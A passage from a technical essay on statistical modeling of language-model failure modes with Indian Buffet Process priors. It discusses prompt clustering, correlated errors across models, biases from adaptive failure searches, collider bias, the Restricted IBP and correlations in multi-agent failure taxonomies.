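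An analyst who has the prompt labels can test the assumption by counting how many pairs of 1s come from the same prompt. If the rows were exchangeable, an average of only 0.4 of the 45 pairs formed by ten 1s would come from the same prompt, and the probability that all ten 1s would land in one prompt is about 4 × 10⁻²². For any other pattern, shuffling the prompt labels many times shows the range of same-prompt pair counts to expect by chance.

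The simplest fix is to keep one row per prompt, chosen at random from its failed answers. In the example, this discards 900 rows, including some that may contain a rare mode. Another option is to merge the ten answers into one row, with a 1 for each mode that appears in any of them. This keeps more information, but a 1 now means that the prompt can trigger the mode. A mode that appears in 10% of the answers to a prompt has a 65% chance of appearing at least once in ten. If new prompts are easy to get, sampling 1,000 prompts once each from the start is better.

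A second reason to prefer more prompts is that the hardest ones dominate the table, along with any quirks in their wording. In a real collection, some answers succeed and don't enter the table. If a model fails on one prompt 90% of the time and on another 10% of the time, ten samples of each give about nine rows from the first and one from the second.

### Outputs from several models

Pooling failures from several models gives a larger table, but the models may fail in different ways. Suppose a mode appears in 2% of the failures of two models and 26% of those of a third, and each model contributes 1,000 rows. The IBP would estimate the mode's frequency at 10%, with a standard deviation of only about 0.5 percentage points, even though none of the models has that frequency. The same happens if a developer updates a model halfway through data collection. Pooling can also make unrelated modes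 appear to occur together.

Another problem is that models answering the same prompts often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have given about 13% and 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.

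Random guessing is a weak baseline for how often wrong answers match, because models choose some wrong options more often than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, instead use the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question would match, for each of the 703 pairs among 38 models. This removes the general appeal of an option and leaves the agreement specific to the pair. Both sources of agreement matter for exchangeability, however. If two models give the same wrong answer because a question is badly worded, their rows are still not independent draws.

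*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. If the models had erred independently, even 15 models with 70% accuracy each would have reached about 95% by majority vote. Fifteen failures on the same legal question may therefore be closer to one observation of a failure mode than to fifteen.

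Choosing models from different families helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, this happens with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected from independent errors, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. The team tested 15 open-weight models on five datasets, reading each model's verdict from its internal activations. With one type of readout, the average correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the rate of shared errors was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8% within them. With another readout, the rate was higher across families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.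 The formula shows why the effect is small. If both models are wrong on 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%, while the rate would be 4% if their errors were independent.

These experiments mostly concern multiple-choice answers and true-or-false claims, so they do not measure how often open-ended outputs share a failure mode. But they are good evidence that running the same prompt on another model does not produce an independent observation. Giving each model its own random set of prompts avoids this problem, although failure modes may still occur at different frequencies in different models.

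### Priors for groups and related models

If throwing away rows would lose too much data, we can replace the IBP with a prior that accounts for their origin. Thibaux and Jordan introduced the hierarchical beta process for data in groups. All groups share one list of modes, and each mode has an overall frequency b. The mode's frequency within each group follows a Beta(cb, c(1 − b)) distribution, where c controls how similar the groups are. With b = 10% and c = 9, the group frequencies have a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of about 9.5 percentage points. A very large c makes the groups nearly identical, and a c close to zero makes each mode appear in almost all of a group's outputs or almost none.

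The groups can be models or prompts. For prompts, this prior accounts for the design effect, because the correlation between two outputs in the same group, given b, is 1/(c + 1). With c = 9 the correlation is 0.1, so ten answers per prompt give the earlier design effect of 1.9. Fitting c to the data estimates how many independent outputs ten answers to one prompt are equivalent to. There is some evidence that this kind of model works for simpler problems. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared methods for calculating intervals around a model's accuracy when questions are clustered, such as several about one passage. Only a Bayesian model of the clusters gave intervals with the right coverage at all the sample sizes tested.

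The main difficulty is computation. James, Lee and Pandey (2024) derived the posterior in *Bayesian Analysis of Generalized Hierarchical Indian Buffet Processes* and found that it depends on hidden counts that an ordinary IBP would let us observe. They obtained fully tractable results for a version in which the cells contain counts instead of zeros and ones. A basic hierarchy also fits poorly when five models answer the same 100 prompts, because each output is then grouped both by model and by prompt, and neither grouping is nested in the other.

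Gershman, Frazier and Blei developed a distance-dependent IBP for data without clear groups. Each output introduces a random number of modes. For every mode, each output links to one output, possibly itself, and is more likely to link to a closer one. An output has the mode if following the links from it leads to the output that introduced the mode. If outputs can only link to themselves or earlier outputs, and all of these count as equally close, the result is the ordinary IBP.

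The analyst has to decide what "close" means. In the example with 100 prompts, we could give outputs from the same prompt a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0.01. An output would then link within its own prompt about half the time. A weight of zero for other prompts would prevent any mode from spreading between them, which defeats the purpose of the table. Measuring distance with embeddings of the failure descriptions is also risky, because the prior would favor shared modes for outputs that already look alike, and the observation model would count the same resemblance again. The sampler must also track a link for every output and every mode.

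For related models, the most natural choice seems to be *The Phylogenetic Indian Buffet Process* (2012), which arranges the rows as the leaves of a family tree. Chen, Gao and Zhao (2015), in *Posterior Contraction Rates of the Phylogenetic Indian Buffet Processes*, describe how it fills the column for each mode. The mode starts as a 0 at the root and can change to a 1 anywhere along the branches, in which case every leaf below that point has the mode. All paths from the root to a leaf have the same length, so every leaf has the same overall probability of having the mode. If every leaf branches directly from the root, the process is the ordinary IBP.

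Suppose a mode has a frequency of 10% and two model versions share the first half of their path. If one version has the mode, the other has it with probability 54%, compared with 10% for an unrelated model. This seems right for a weakness inherited from a common ancestor, but the phylogenetic IBP is much less suitable for single outputs. If a mode arose on the branch leading to one version, every failure of that version would have to show it, but a model that is bad at arithmetic doesn't make an arithmetic slip in every failed answer. It therefore fits a table with one row per model better than a table with one row per output, but a table with one row per model can't show which outputs share a mode.

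Chen and colleagues proved that a tree which matches the true groups gives a better bound than the IBP on how quickly the posterior approaches the true pattern of sharing. A wrong tree gives the same bound as the IBP, so the method should be fairly safe to try. However, the proof uses the linear-Gaussian model and requires far more measurements per row than the number of rows times the square of the number of modes. With ten modes, that means far more than 100,000 measurements per output for 1,000 outputs, or far more than 2,000 per model for 20 models, which is more realistic.

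We would also need to know the tree, and release histories help in some cases. Among Ali's 24 models, the two pairs with the most similar leftover errors were Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B. But in the leaderboard data of Kim and colleagues, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although they have no publicly known connection. A tree based on company names would place these two models far apart.

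Tieman and Markou propose measuring how related two models are from their outputs alone. They compress the models' answers to the same open-ended prompts, both together and separately, and correct for the answers' length and mix of characters. On all ten benchmarks, models whose answers had more structure in common also shared more wrong answers, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average correlation was modest, at about 0.2, so the method could supply a rough distance between models but not a precise family tree.

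### Searches that learn from earlier failures

Adaptive searches find failures efficiently by choosing each new prompt based on earlier results. ProbeLLM, a system by Huang and colleagues, builds a tree of test questions. It scores each branch by the share of its questions that caused failures, plus a bonus for branches it has rarely expanded. If it has expanded two branches ten times each and found eight failures in one and two in the other, it will expand the first one next. It then generates a new question with either a "Micro" step, which changes details of an existing question, such as a name or an attribute, or a "Macro" step, which looks for topics that the search has not covered.

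Micro steps overrepresent one failure in the table by producing many variants of it, while Macro steps may underrepresent topics that are common among real users by avoiding them. The mix of steps also changes from run to run. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Macro steps made up 36% of the search that started from one benchmark and 76% of the search that started from another.

*Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a search method called stochastic error ascent. The method first tests a model on questions about 40 random Wikipedia paragraphs. It then retrieves paragraphs similar to those where the model got more than half the questions wrong, tests the model on 40 of them, and repeats. The error rate averaged 38% across eight models, compared with 30% for a rival search method, and tended to rise with each step for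 all eight. A question's position in the search therefore helps predict whether the model will fail. The mix of modes among the failures very likely changes too, because the method keeps searching near earlier errors, though the rising error rate alone does not prove this.

A sequence can be exchangeable even if each draw depends on the earlier ones. In Pólya's urn, we draw a ball at random and put it back together with another of the same color, and the resulting sequence of colors is exchangeable. If the urn starts with one red and one blue ball, the share of red balls settles to a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A search that reinforced two equally common failure modes in this way could produce an exchangeable table in which one mode has 80% of the failures. With 1,000 rows, fitting the IBP would give that share a standard deviation of about 0.013. De Finetti's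 hidden frequency would exist, but it would describe that run of the search rather than the language model.

Real searches also have biases that persist from run to run. Suppose modes A and B are equally common among ordinary failures, but small changes to a question that triggers A cause the same failure 80% of the time, compared with only 10% for B. If a search finds one example of each and tries 20 variants of each, it will collect about 17 failures with A and three with B. Repeating the search would give roughly the same misleading ratio.

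This is why the priors for groups and related models don't solve the problem by themselves. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred probes, each based on the last, has run one trial, and that a new trial must start over with a different seed or operator. Treating each complete search as a group in a hierarchical beta process could give a sound estimate of how much results vary between searches, but the overall frequency would still be an average over searches, with A much more frequent than B.

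The distance-dependent IBP could give less weight to the 17 similar failures, and ProbeLLM's search tree could serve as the tree of a phylogenetic IBP. But both priors assume that the distances or the tree are fixed before the modes appear. The search adds prompts and branches where it has already found failures, so the tree's shape depends on the modes. More fundamentally, these priors describe how rows resemble each other and contain no information about the prompts that the search did not try.

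We could correct the frequencies by giving less weight to prompts the search favored, but we would need to know how likely it was to choose each prompt. This is hard to determine for ProbeLLM because a language model writes the questions. In stochastic error ascent, paragraphs outside the retrieved set have no chance of selection after the first step, and weighting cannot correct for prompts the search could not choose. We could instead fit a model that predicts the failure modes from the prompt, using successful answers as well as failures. Because the search chooses prompts based only on recorded results, this model could in principle learn from all of the search's data. We could then average its predictions over the prompts that users send, but the result would depend on how well the model predicts failures in regions the search barely visited.

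It is easier to separate finding failure modes from measuring how common they are. An adaptive search can supply candidate modes, which become questions on the judge's checklist. A fresh random sample of prompts can then show how common each mode is. A mode that accounts for 1% of failures has a 95% chance of appearing at least once among 299 randomly sampled failures. The IBP should be fitted to the random sample, without the search results.

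## How many modes does one failure have?

Under the IBP, a failure table should be mostly zeros. This combines two claims, that each output shows few modes (so most rows contain few 1s) and that most modes appear in few outputs (so most columns do too). A collection can satisfy one claim without the other. If every failure had exactly one of three equally common modes, the rows would be as sparse as possible, but each column would have a 1 in a third of its cells. The one-parameter IBP ties both claims to α, so we need to test them separately.

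### Failures without a mode

In the IBP, the number of modes per output follows a Poisson distribution with mean α. With α = 1, 37% of outputs are expected to have no mode, 37% one, 18% two and 8% three or more. *Restricted Indian Buffet Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Williamson, 2015) explains that this distribution is hard to avoid because it arises when each output can show any of infinitely many modes, each independently of the others. The two- and three-parameter versions of the IBP change how widely outputs share modes, but the number of modes per output still follows a Poisson distribution.

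If every row is a failure, the 37% of rows expected to be empty when α = 1 can be unexplained failures, which are common in practice. In *PrefixGuard* (2026), AI reviewers searched the records of 500 failed agent runs for five kinds of problem. They found at least one of the five in 224 runs and only other kinds of problem in 129, and they could not assess the remaining 147. Of the 353 runs they could assess, 37% had empty rows. The match with α = 1 is a coincidence, because the share depends on the length of the list, and a sixth column would have filled some of the empty rows. The 147 unassessed runs have missing cells, and entering these as zeros would raise the share of empty rows to 55% and lower the estimate of α.

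An empty row can also be a contradiction. If modes are defined as causes of failure and every failure has a cause, then no row can be empty, but the prior still gives probability to tables with empty rows. *Restricting exchangeable nonparametric distributions* (Williamson, Ghahramani and colleagues, 2012) describes a similar problem in hidden Markov models, where a row can list the states that may follow the current one. An empty row would then mean that no state can come next, not even the current one again.

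Allowing empty rows seems better for discovering failure modes, since an analyst can use them to choose which outputs to read next. If the model had to give every failure a mode, it would put a one-off accident in the nearest existing column or create a new column just for it.

The number of modes we measure also depends on the labeler's instructions. *WorldBench* (2026) assigns each failed agent run to exactly one of five categories, including malformed loops and reaching the step limit. A run that repeats a malformed action until it reaches the limit fits both categories but gets only one label. In *ACCORD* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 could give a run several of seven labels, but it added a second or third only for a causally distinct error. Both rules are reasonable for summarizing failures, but comparing the resulting row totals with a Poisson distribution would mostly test the labeling rules.

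### What happens when we keep only the failures

A collection of failures leaves out the outputs that succeeded, which can make unrelated modes look related. Suppose modes A and B each appear in 10% of all outputs, independently. Either one makes an output fail, and nothing else does. A thousand outputs would then divide as follows.

| | B present | B absent |
|---|---|---|
| A present | 10 | 90 |
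| A absent | 90 | 810 |

The 810 outputs in the last cell succeed, so they are not in the failure table. Each mode appears in 100 of the 190 failures. If the modes were independent among the failures, about 53 failures would have both, but only 10 do. The correlation between A and B among the failures is −0.90, because a failure without A must have B.

Statisticians call this collider bias. Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2016), in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables*, derive its exact size for two independent causes of a shared effect. In the notation of our example, their result is

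cov(A, B | failure) = a(1 − a) · b(1 − b) · (f₁₁f₀₀ − f₁₀f₀₁) / P(failure)²

Here a and b are the frequencies of modes A and B among all outputs. An output fails with probability f₁₁ if it has both modes, f₁₀ if it has only A, f₀₁ if it has only B and f₀₀ if it has neither. In the example, f₀₀ is 0 and the others are 1, so the covariance among the failures is −0.0081/0.19², or −0.224. Each mode has a variance of 0.249 among the failures, so the correlation is −0.224/0.249, or −0.90.

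The bias can also be positive. Suppose 1% of outputs with neither mode fail, 5% of those with one mode, and 90% of those with both. The term in parentheses is then 0.009 − 0.0025, and the correlation between the modes among failures is +0.31, although the modes are independent among all outputs. Nguyen and colleagues mention a classic medical case where diabetes and gallbladder inflammation, unrelated in the population, can have a correlation of either sign among hospital patients. We therefore can't correct for selection by assuming that it always lowers the correlation.

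With more modes, the effect on any one pair is smaller. If ten independent modes each appear in 10% of outputs and each is enough to cause failure, the correlation between any two among the failures is about −0.06, but the model fails 65% of the time. If each mode appears in only 1% of outputs, the model fails 9.6% of the time and the correlation is −0.106, close to the −0.111 we would get if every failure had exactly one of ten equally common modes.

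The average failure in that last example has only 1.05 modes. A reliable model should almost never show two modes at once if its modes are independent and each is enough to cause failure. If a reliable model's failures often have several modes, either the modes share causes or some of them aren't enough to cause failure on their own.

Failures selected from the outputs are still exchangeable, since they are independent draws from one source. But selecting them breaks the IBP's assumption that the columns are independent given their frequencies, and it changes what the frequencies mean. Mode A appears in 10% of all outputs but 53% of failures. If engineers fixed mode B, A would appear in 100% of failures while still appearing in 10% of all outputs.

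### Including successful outputs

The most direct fix is to include successful outputs as rows in the table. In the two-mode example, this brings the correlation back to zero, and an empty row then represents a success. Empty rows make up 81% of the table, close to the 82% expected under a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.2 modes per output.

The main drawback is the amount of labeling. If a model fails 1% of the time, a random sample with 1,000 failures also contains about 99,000 successes. An analyst could label only some of the successes, but would then have to weight them. With 190 failures and 190 unweighted successes, the correlation in the example would still be −0.22. Counting each success about 4.3 times would bring it back to zero. The usual Gibbs sampler counts every row once, so the analyst would have to modify it to use these weights.

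### Choosing the number of modes per output

The Restricted IBP is a remedy that doesn't require successes. It takes the modes and their frequencies from a beta process, as before, but lets the analyst choose f, the distribution of the number of modes per output. In one of several equivalent constructions that Doshi-Velez and Williamson describe, each output gets its row in two steps.

1. Draw the number of modes, J, from f.
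2. Choose a set of J modes, where the probability of each set is proportional to the product of its modes' odds. A mode with frequency p has odds of p/(1 − p).

Suppose three modes, A, B and C, have frequencies of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Their odds are 1, 1/4 and 1/9. If an output has exactly one mode, the probability is 73% that it is A, 18% that it is B and 8% that it is C. If an output has exactly two, the probability is 64% that they are A and B, 29% that they are A and C, and 7% that they are B and C.

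Each row now has room for only a limited number of modes, so its cells are no longer independent. This lets the prior describe the effect of selection. In the 190 failures above, 94.7% have one mode and 5.3% have two. With those values for f and equal odds for A and B, the Restricted IBP reproduces their correlation of −0.90 exactly.

It doesn't show how common the modes are among all outputs, though. Doubling the odds in the three-mode example changes the frequencies to 0.67, 0.33 and 0.18 but leaves the probability of every row the same. Doshi-Velez and Williamson show that even infinitely many rows would not reveal the overall scale of the odds. We still need successes to learn that a mode appears in, say, 10% of outputs.

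The analyst can choose an f that rules out empty rows or requires exactly one mode per row. A negative binomial distribution, which has a heavier tail than the Poisson, allows a collection where most failures have one mode and a few have fifteen. The analyst can also use a different f for each group, such as short answers and long agent runs, and then the rows are exchangeable only within a group. Even setting f to Poisson(α) doesn't reproduce the ordinary IBP. With α = 3, the row totals within one table would have a variance of 3, compared with an expected 1.5 under the IBP.

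One way to control the number of modes per output is to run the ordinary buffet and discard customers with the wrong number of dishes. The remaining rows are exchangeable only if the discarded customers still count toward the dishes' popularity. Suppose they don't count, α = 1, and each output must have exactly one mode. If the first output has mode A, the probability that the second has A and the third has a new mode B is 2/21, or 0.095. The probability that the second has B and the third has A is 1/8, or 0.125. If the rows were exchangeable, these two orders would have the same probability.

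The paper also suggests accepting a row with J modes with probability f(J), but the number of modes per accepted row follows f only if f allows a single value. With α = 1, rows with one mode are twice as common as rows with two. If f gives one and two modes a probability of one half each, the procedure accepts both kinds of row at the same rate, so the two-to-one ratio remains. Drawing J from f first and then generating rows until one has J modes avoids the problem.

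### How well the Restricted IBP works

Doshi-Velez and Williamson first tested the prior on artificial data with 15 hidden features. Of 500 observations, 400 had 14 features and 100 had one. The ordinary IBP tended to assign no features to the single-feature observations and to describe the others with a few generic features. The Restricted IBP came much closer to the true features, but it had a big advantage because the researchers gave it the true number of features in each observation, to within one.

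The data in their next test are more like a collection of failures. Of 500 artificial observations, 80% had exactly one feature, and the number of features in each of the others followed a Poisson distribution with a mean of 3, 6, 9 or 12. When the mean was 3, the Restricted IBP predicted held-out data slightly worse than the ordinary IBP, which the researchers attribute to slower convergence. At the higher means it predicted better, even without being given the group each observation belonged to.

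The researchers also used three real datasets: recordings of musical notes and chords, newsgroup posts, and news stories from the American broadcaster NPR. They fitted each prior with a Gibbs sampler and with a hybrid of sampling and variational inference. The table gives the log-likelihood of held-out data; values closer to zero are better.

| Data | IBP, Gibbs | Restricted, Gibbs | IBP, hybrid | Restricted, hybrid |
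|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chords | −2,320 | −2,260 | −2,120 | −2,110 |
| Newsgroups | −23,700 | −23,700 | −24,300 | −23,800 |
| NPR | −57,900 | −54,600 | −70,700 | −177,000 |

The Restricted IBP did as well or better in five of the six comparisons and far worse in the sixth, and its Gibbs sampler took 35% to 77% longer. Here too, it had extra information, the number of features in each item. This number was accurate for the chords, since a single note has one feature and a three-note chord has three. For the newsgroups, the researchers guessed it from the length of each post, a choice they describe as somewhat arbitrary. The results therefore partly measure how useful the extra information was.

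In a test without such hints, Williamson and colleagues (2012) modeled which words appeared in newsgroup posts, using a negative binomial distribution for the number of different words per post. The restricted model assigned 62.2% of new posts to the right newsgroup, compared with 59.1% for the ordinary IBP. But the columns in this test were visible words, so the researchers could directly measure how the number of different words varied across posts. The number of hidden failure modes per output is much harder to measure.

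Utkovski, Pradier and colleagues (2017), in *Economic Complexity Unfolded*, used a version of the Restricted IBP to infer hidden features of 126 countries from data on which of 744 products each country had an advantage in exporting. They used a negative binomial distribution for the number of features per country because diversified economies should have many more capabilities than others. They also added a feature that every country has, so that the other features could be sparser.

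Their model predicted held-out entries about as well as the ordinary IBP. Its log perplexity was 1.62, compared with 1.59 for the IBP (lower is better). Its features were somewhat more coherent, meaning the products in each feature more often occurred together in countries' exports. It also captured the countries with many exports, which a sparse version of the IBP underestimated. But the model differed from the IBP in several ways at once, so we can't attribute these results to the row totals alone.

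For failures, the Restricted IBP seems most useful when people have carefully labeled a random sample, which would give a reasonable estimate of f. If f is only a guess, the ordinary IBP may do about as well.

### How many failures share a mode

The claim that most modes appear in few outputs needs a different test. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) had groups of language models debate questions from eight datasets, which covered subjects including medicine, finance and programming. The groups typically had three, five or seven agents, and most debates outside programming lasted at most five rounds. Of 7,300 debates, 3,543 ended in a wrong answer, and they analyzed the 3,211 of these that lasted more than one round.

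GPT-5.4-nano summarized each failed debate and gave it three to eight tags. The team sorted the tags into 26 labels under six broad categories. Three people labeled 200 of the debates, and the automatic labels matched theirs well. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.91 for the broad categories and 0.84 for the 26 labels.

Of the failed debates, 94.9% have a recovery failure, in which the group misses a chance to correct an error, and 83.4% have a consensus failure, in which it settles on an answer in a flawed way. The published counts imply that the average failed debate has 3.3 of the six categories and 4.2 of the 26 labels. But the model had to produce at least three tags, which made low totals unlikely. Some errors also tended to follow others, so several labels may describe one chain of events.

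Two modes this common are unusual under the IBP prior but don't contradict it. In the beta-process formula from Broderick and colleagues, the expected number of modes with a frequency above x is α ln(1/x). With α = 3, close to the average number of categories per debate, the expected number above 83.4% is about 0.54. The actual number follows a Poisson distribution, so the probability of at least one such mode is 42% and the probability of at least two is 10%.

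The broad categories fit the prior even worse when we also consider how few there are. With α = 3, the expected number of modes in 3,211 failures is 26, but there are only six categories. Six modes fit best with α at about 0.7. At that value, the expected number of modes present in more than 83.4% of failures is only 0.13, and the probability of at least two is less than 1%.

With the 26 detailed labels, the best value of α is almost exactly 3, so we can compare the whole range of frequencies.

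| Share of failed debates with the label | Labels found | Labels expected, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | 2 | 2.1 |
| 10% to 50% | 12 | 4.8 |
| 1% to 10% | 8 | 6.9 |
| Under 1% | 4 | 12.2 |

The most common labels fit the prior well. Persistent wrong framing after a correction appears in 62.1% of failed debates, and premature consensus in 59.6%. But far more labels fall between 10% and 50% than expected under the prior, which gives 12 or more a probability of only about 0.4%. There are also fewer rare labels than expected. The labeling procedure may explain part of this, because one of its prompts included an instruction not to keep tiny one-off labels. We therefore can't tell whether rare modes are scarce in these debates or whether the procedure merged them into larger ones.

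If common modes prove typical, the two-parameter IBP can accommodate them. Lowering its second parameter from 1 to 0.5, with α still at 3, raises the expected number of modes above 83.4% from 0.54 to 1.3 and lowers the expected total number of modes from 26 to 15. The row totals remain Poisson, so this change doesn't replace the Restricted IBP.

A debate that goes on for several rounds and still ends in a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to recover. The 94.9% may therefore largely result from how the team selected the debates. A column that is nearly all 1s also does little to distinguish one failure from another.

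### The same errors in successful debates

Pitre and colleagues also labeled 500 successful debates from the six datasets that don't involve programming. The labeling model was not given the outcome and had the option of reporting no errors. It found at least one error in 91.2% of these debates, and an average of 2.4 per debate. A Poisson distribution with a mean of 2.4 gives at least one error in 90.9% of cases. This agreement mildly supports the IBP, but it tests only one point of the distribution, and two errors in a debate can have the same label.

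The table compares these debates with failures from the same datasets. The last column, calculated from the published rates, shows what share of the debates with each error would have failed if the collection had equal numbers of failures and successes.

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates | Share that failed in an equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent wrong framing | 8% | 60% | 88% |
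| Coordination | 14% | 53% | 79% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% | 78% |
| Recovery | 37% | 94% | 72% |
| Consensus | 51% | 93% | 65% |
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% | 50% |
| Tool or evidence use | 39% | 38% | 49% |

Reasoning errors are equally common in failed and successful debates, so finding one in a failed debate is no evidence that it caused the failure. Persistent wrong framing is a much better candidate. However, the labeling prompt for the failed debates assumed that something had gone wrong, so the two sets of labels aren't fully comparable. Communication errors were more common in the successful debates (34.6% compared with 18.4%). The team attributes this mostly to the different prompts, and therefore interprets only the large gaps.

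These results complicate the plan to include successes, because nine out of ten successful debates contain errors. Ruiz and colleagues set the rows of people without a diagnosis to zero in advance, but doing the same for successful debates would erase those errors. An analyst should label successes and failures with the same prompt, which should not reveal the outcome, and record the outcome separately from the modes.

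## Do failure modes occur independently?

The IBP assumes that failure modes occur independently once we know how common each one is. This seems unlikely for real failures, because a single cause, such as a forgotten instruction, can produce several problems at once. Keeping only the outputs that failed also creates correlations between modes, as in the two-mode example.

The prior assumes that failure modes occur independently, but a fitted table can depart from this assumption. Apart from a correction for identical columns, the formula for a table's probability uses only the column totals. Suppose two modes each appear in 30 of 100 outputs. A table where they overlap in 25 outputs has the same prior probability as one where they overlap in nine. The prior favors an overlap of about nine only because far more tables have that overlap. If the data clearly show which outputs have which modes,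 the posterior will reproduce the real overlap.

The prior matters more when the data are ambiguous. In the earlier Gibbs update, a mode had a prior probability of 20%, and one flag from the judge raised it to 60%. Suppose the output also has a second mode, and half of the outputs with the second mode also have the first. The prior should then be 50%, and the flag should raise it to 86%. The IBP sampler still starts from 20% and reaches only 60%. A fitted table will therefore tend to understate how often modes occur together, unless the judge's errors have the opposite effect.

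To check whether two modes with frequencies a and b occur independently, we compare the share of outputs that have both with the product ab. Dividing the gap by √(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)) gives the correlation, and multiplying the correlation by √N, where N is the number of outputs, gives the gap in standard deviations. The check is weak for rare modes. Two independent modes with frequencies of 2% would occur together in an average of 0.4 outputs per 1,000. Finding four outputs with both would be strong evidence of a link, but independent modes would produce none 67% of the time, so finding none can't show that the modes exclude each other.

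### Two results from one survey

Two analyses of the psychiatric survey of 43,093 people produced different results. In one, Ruiz and colleagues fitted the IBP to 20 diagnoses and found one feature that raised the risk of every disorder, one for substance use and antisocial personality disorder, and one for mood and anxiety disorders.

| Pair of features | Expected share with both | Observed share | Gap in standard deviations |
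|---|---|---|---|
| General, substance use | 0.0025 | 0.0028 | +1.5 |
| General, mood and anxiety | 0.0017 | 0.0012 | −2.6 |
| Substance use, mood and anxiety | 0.0007 | 0.0009 | +1.2 |

The team says these differences are not statistically significant. The gap of −2.6, calculated here from the published frequencies, is borderline for one of three comparisons. But it corresponds to a correlation of only −0.013, so the three features are independent for most practical purposes.

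The other analysis used the 52 criteria for seven personality disorders and produced ten features. Leaving aside the feature they judged spurious, the researchers found positive correlations for all but two pairs of features, with gaps of 3 to 42 standard deviations. For example, 14.0% of people had a feature for paranoid personality disorder, and 1.9% had a rarer feature that combined paranoid, avoidant and dependent traits. If the features were independent, 0.26% would have both, but 1.25% did.

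The correlation for that pair is only about 0.21, and no pair exceeds about 0.24. The gaps sound enormous because the sample is so large. Even small correlations add up over ten features, though. If the features were independent, 22% of people would have none of them, but 35% had none.

The general feature in the smaller analysis may explain the contrast. It raises the risk of every disorder, so it can account for much of their co-occurrence. Most of the ten features follow particular disorders instead, so that co-occurrence appears as correlation between columns. The fitting procedure may also have contributed. The ten features came from six preliminary samplers, each of which used the criteria for avoidant personality disorder and one other disorder. No sampler used the criteria for both paranoid and schizoid personality disorder, for example, so none could detect a feature shared by those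 two.

If this explanation is right, independence depends partly on how finely the columns divide the failures. Five narrow columns for different ways of losing track of the task would be correlated, but merging them into one broad column might leave the remaining columns nearly independent.

### Correlations between the failure modes of agents

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known table of agent failures. Six experts read 150 traces and developed a taxonomy called MAST, which groups 14 failure modes into three categories: system design (for example, needlessly repeating steps), misalignment (for example, ignoring another agent's input) and verification (for example, stopping too early).

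OpenAI's o1 then labeled 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks. The agents ran on several GPT-4 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and CodeLlama-7B, all far behind the models of late 2026. o1 agreed with experts at κ = 0.77 when its prompt included worked examples, and at κ = 0.58 when it did not. Each trace can have any number of failure modes, so the labels have the form of a failure table, although they also cover successful runs.

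The correlations between the three categories ranged from 0.17 to 0.32. Cemri and colleagues consider these low and reasonably take them as evidence that the categories describe different things, but this doesn't make the categories independent. With 1,642 independent traces, a correlation of 0.17 is about seven standard deviations from zero. Correlations between individual modes reached 0.63. The team warns that an automated judge might confuse modes that have similar symptoms but different causes.

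A judge's confusion can't explain every strong correlation, though. *IDE-Bench* (2026) tested 15 models on 80 programming tasks and used fixed rules to detect 12 failure modes. A failed run counts as "thrashing" if the agent edits the same file more than four times, and as "context loss" if it reads the same file more than five times. Of about 3,170 failed runs, 28.2% had thrashing and 27.6% had context loss. If the two were independent, 7.8% of failed runs would have both, but 18.9% did, a correlation of 0.55.

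The rules probably cause much of this. Both count repeated actions on one file, and agents went back to reading a file after 56% of their edits. An agent that struggles with one file for a long time can easily trigger both rules, whether or not it has forgotten anything, so the two columns partly measure the same struggle.

### How pooling creates correlation

Modes can be independent within every system and still correlate when we pool the systems. Suppose modes A and B occur independently in one system, each in half of its outputs, and never occur in another system. Each system contributes half of the table. Each mode then has a frequency of 0.25 in the whole table, so if they were independent there, 6.25% of outputs would have both. But a quarter of the first system's outputs have both, which is 12.5% of the table. The covariance is 0.0625, each variance is 0.1875, and the correlation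 is 0.33.

With two equal halves, the covariance from pooling is

(a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂)/4

where a₁ and a₂ are mode A's frequencies in the two halves, and b₁ and b₂ are mode B's. If mode A appears only in one system and mode B only in the other, with the same frequencies as before, the correlation is −0.33. Moderate differences matter much less. If both modes have a frequency of 30% in one half and 10% in the other, the correlation is only 0.06.

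Cemri and colleagues found that the MAST systems fail in different ways. AppWorld often stopped too early, OpenManus tended to repeat steps, and HyperAgent mostly repeated steps and verified results incorrectly. On the same programming tasks, MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer design and misalignment failures than ChatDev but 1.56 times as many verification failures. Pooling the results from these two systems would push design and misalignment failures toward a positive correlation with each other and a negative correlation with verification failures.

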